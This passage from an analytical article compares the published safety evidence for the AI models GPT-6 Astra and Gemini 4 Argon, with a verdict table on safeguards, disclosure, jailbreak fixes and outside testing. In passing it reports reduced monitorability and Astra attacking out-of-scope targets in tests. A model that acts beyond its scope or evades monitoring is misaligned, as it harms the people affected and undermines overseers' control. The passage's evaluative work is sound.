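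Google's list of cards contains no Pro model between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Argon in the autumn. That gap could reflect a cancelled release, a change of names or an ordinary schedule, so it isn't evidence of a safety delay. To check repairs, a reader would look for a fault that Google found in Argon and the result of testing it again. They would also look for named outside testers, because Google promises to involve outsiders only "where required or appropriate", which leaves much of the choice to Google.

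### The verdicts

The Astra column is based on the full card and outside results. The Argon column is based on Google's framework, its safety page, its list of cards and news of the launch, but not on the contents of the Argon card. "Cannot be told" in that column therefore means that the card may answer the question, and does not imply that Google hid the answer.

| Claim | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
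|---|---|---|
| The safeguards are sufficient for release | **Cannot be told.** OpenAI gives no pass mark, and the out-of-scope attack test has no published result with safeguards on | **Cannot be told.** The general claim names no safeguards for Argon |
| The company delayed work over a named danger | **Supported** for training. The length of any release delay is unknown | **Cannot be told.** A gap between models has many possible causes |
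| The company published a safety document with the model | **Supported.** The card appeared on launch day | **Cannot be told.** A card existed by October 13, but the list doesn't give its first date |
| The company published unfavourable findings | **Supported.** OpenAI reported the fall in monitorability prominently | **Cannot be told.** The card and any safety report would show this |
| The company fixed known faults before launch | **Cannot be told.** OpenAI gives no retest of the newest jailbreaks | **Cannot be told.** The general documents describe no particular fault |
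| The model stays within its scope better than its predecessor | **Contradicted** as a general claim. Astra did better on OpenAI's tests but worse than Sol on the UK institute's | **Cannot be told.** The general documents contain no comparison |
| Outsiders tested the model and could state their doubts | **Supported.** Their reservations appear in the card, though they had little time | **Cannot be told.** The general documents name no testers for Argon |

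Almost all the difference between the columns comes from how much evidence was available for each model. OpenAI has four verdicts of "supported" because it published a long card and let outsiders test the model. It also has the only "contradicted" verdict, for much the same reason, since nobody can contradict a claim about behaviour without results to compare it with. Google's column would be the same whether Argon had attacked out-of-scope targets in half of all runs or in none.

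The table justifies more confidence that OpenAI has a working process for finding faults, but it isn't a safety ranking for customers choosing between the two models. For Argon, the existence of a card raises a reader's estimate only from 50% to 54% on the earlier illustrative figures. The card's contents could change that estimate much more, in either direction.

The most useful addition would be a direct comparison of Astra and Argon. The UK institute already has a test that distinguishes Astra from Sol. If it ran that test on Argon, once with Google's filters off and once with them on, a buyer would learn more about the two models' relative safety from the results than from anything in the table.
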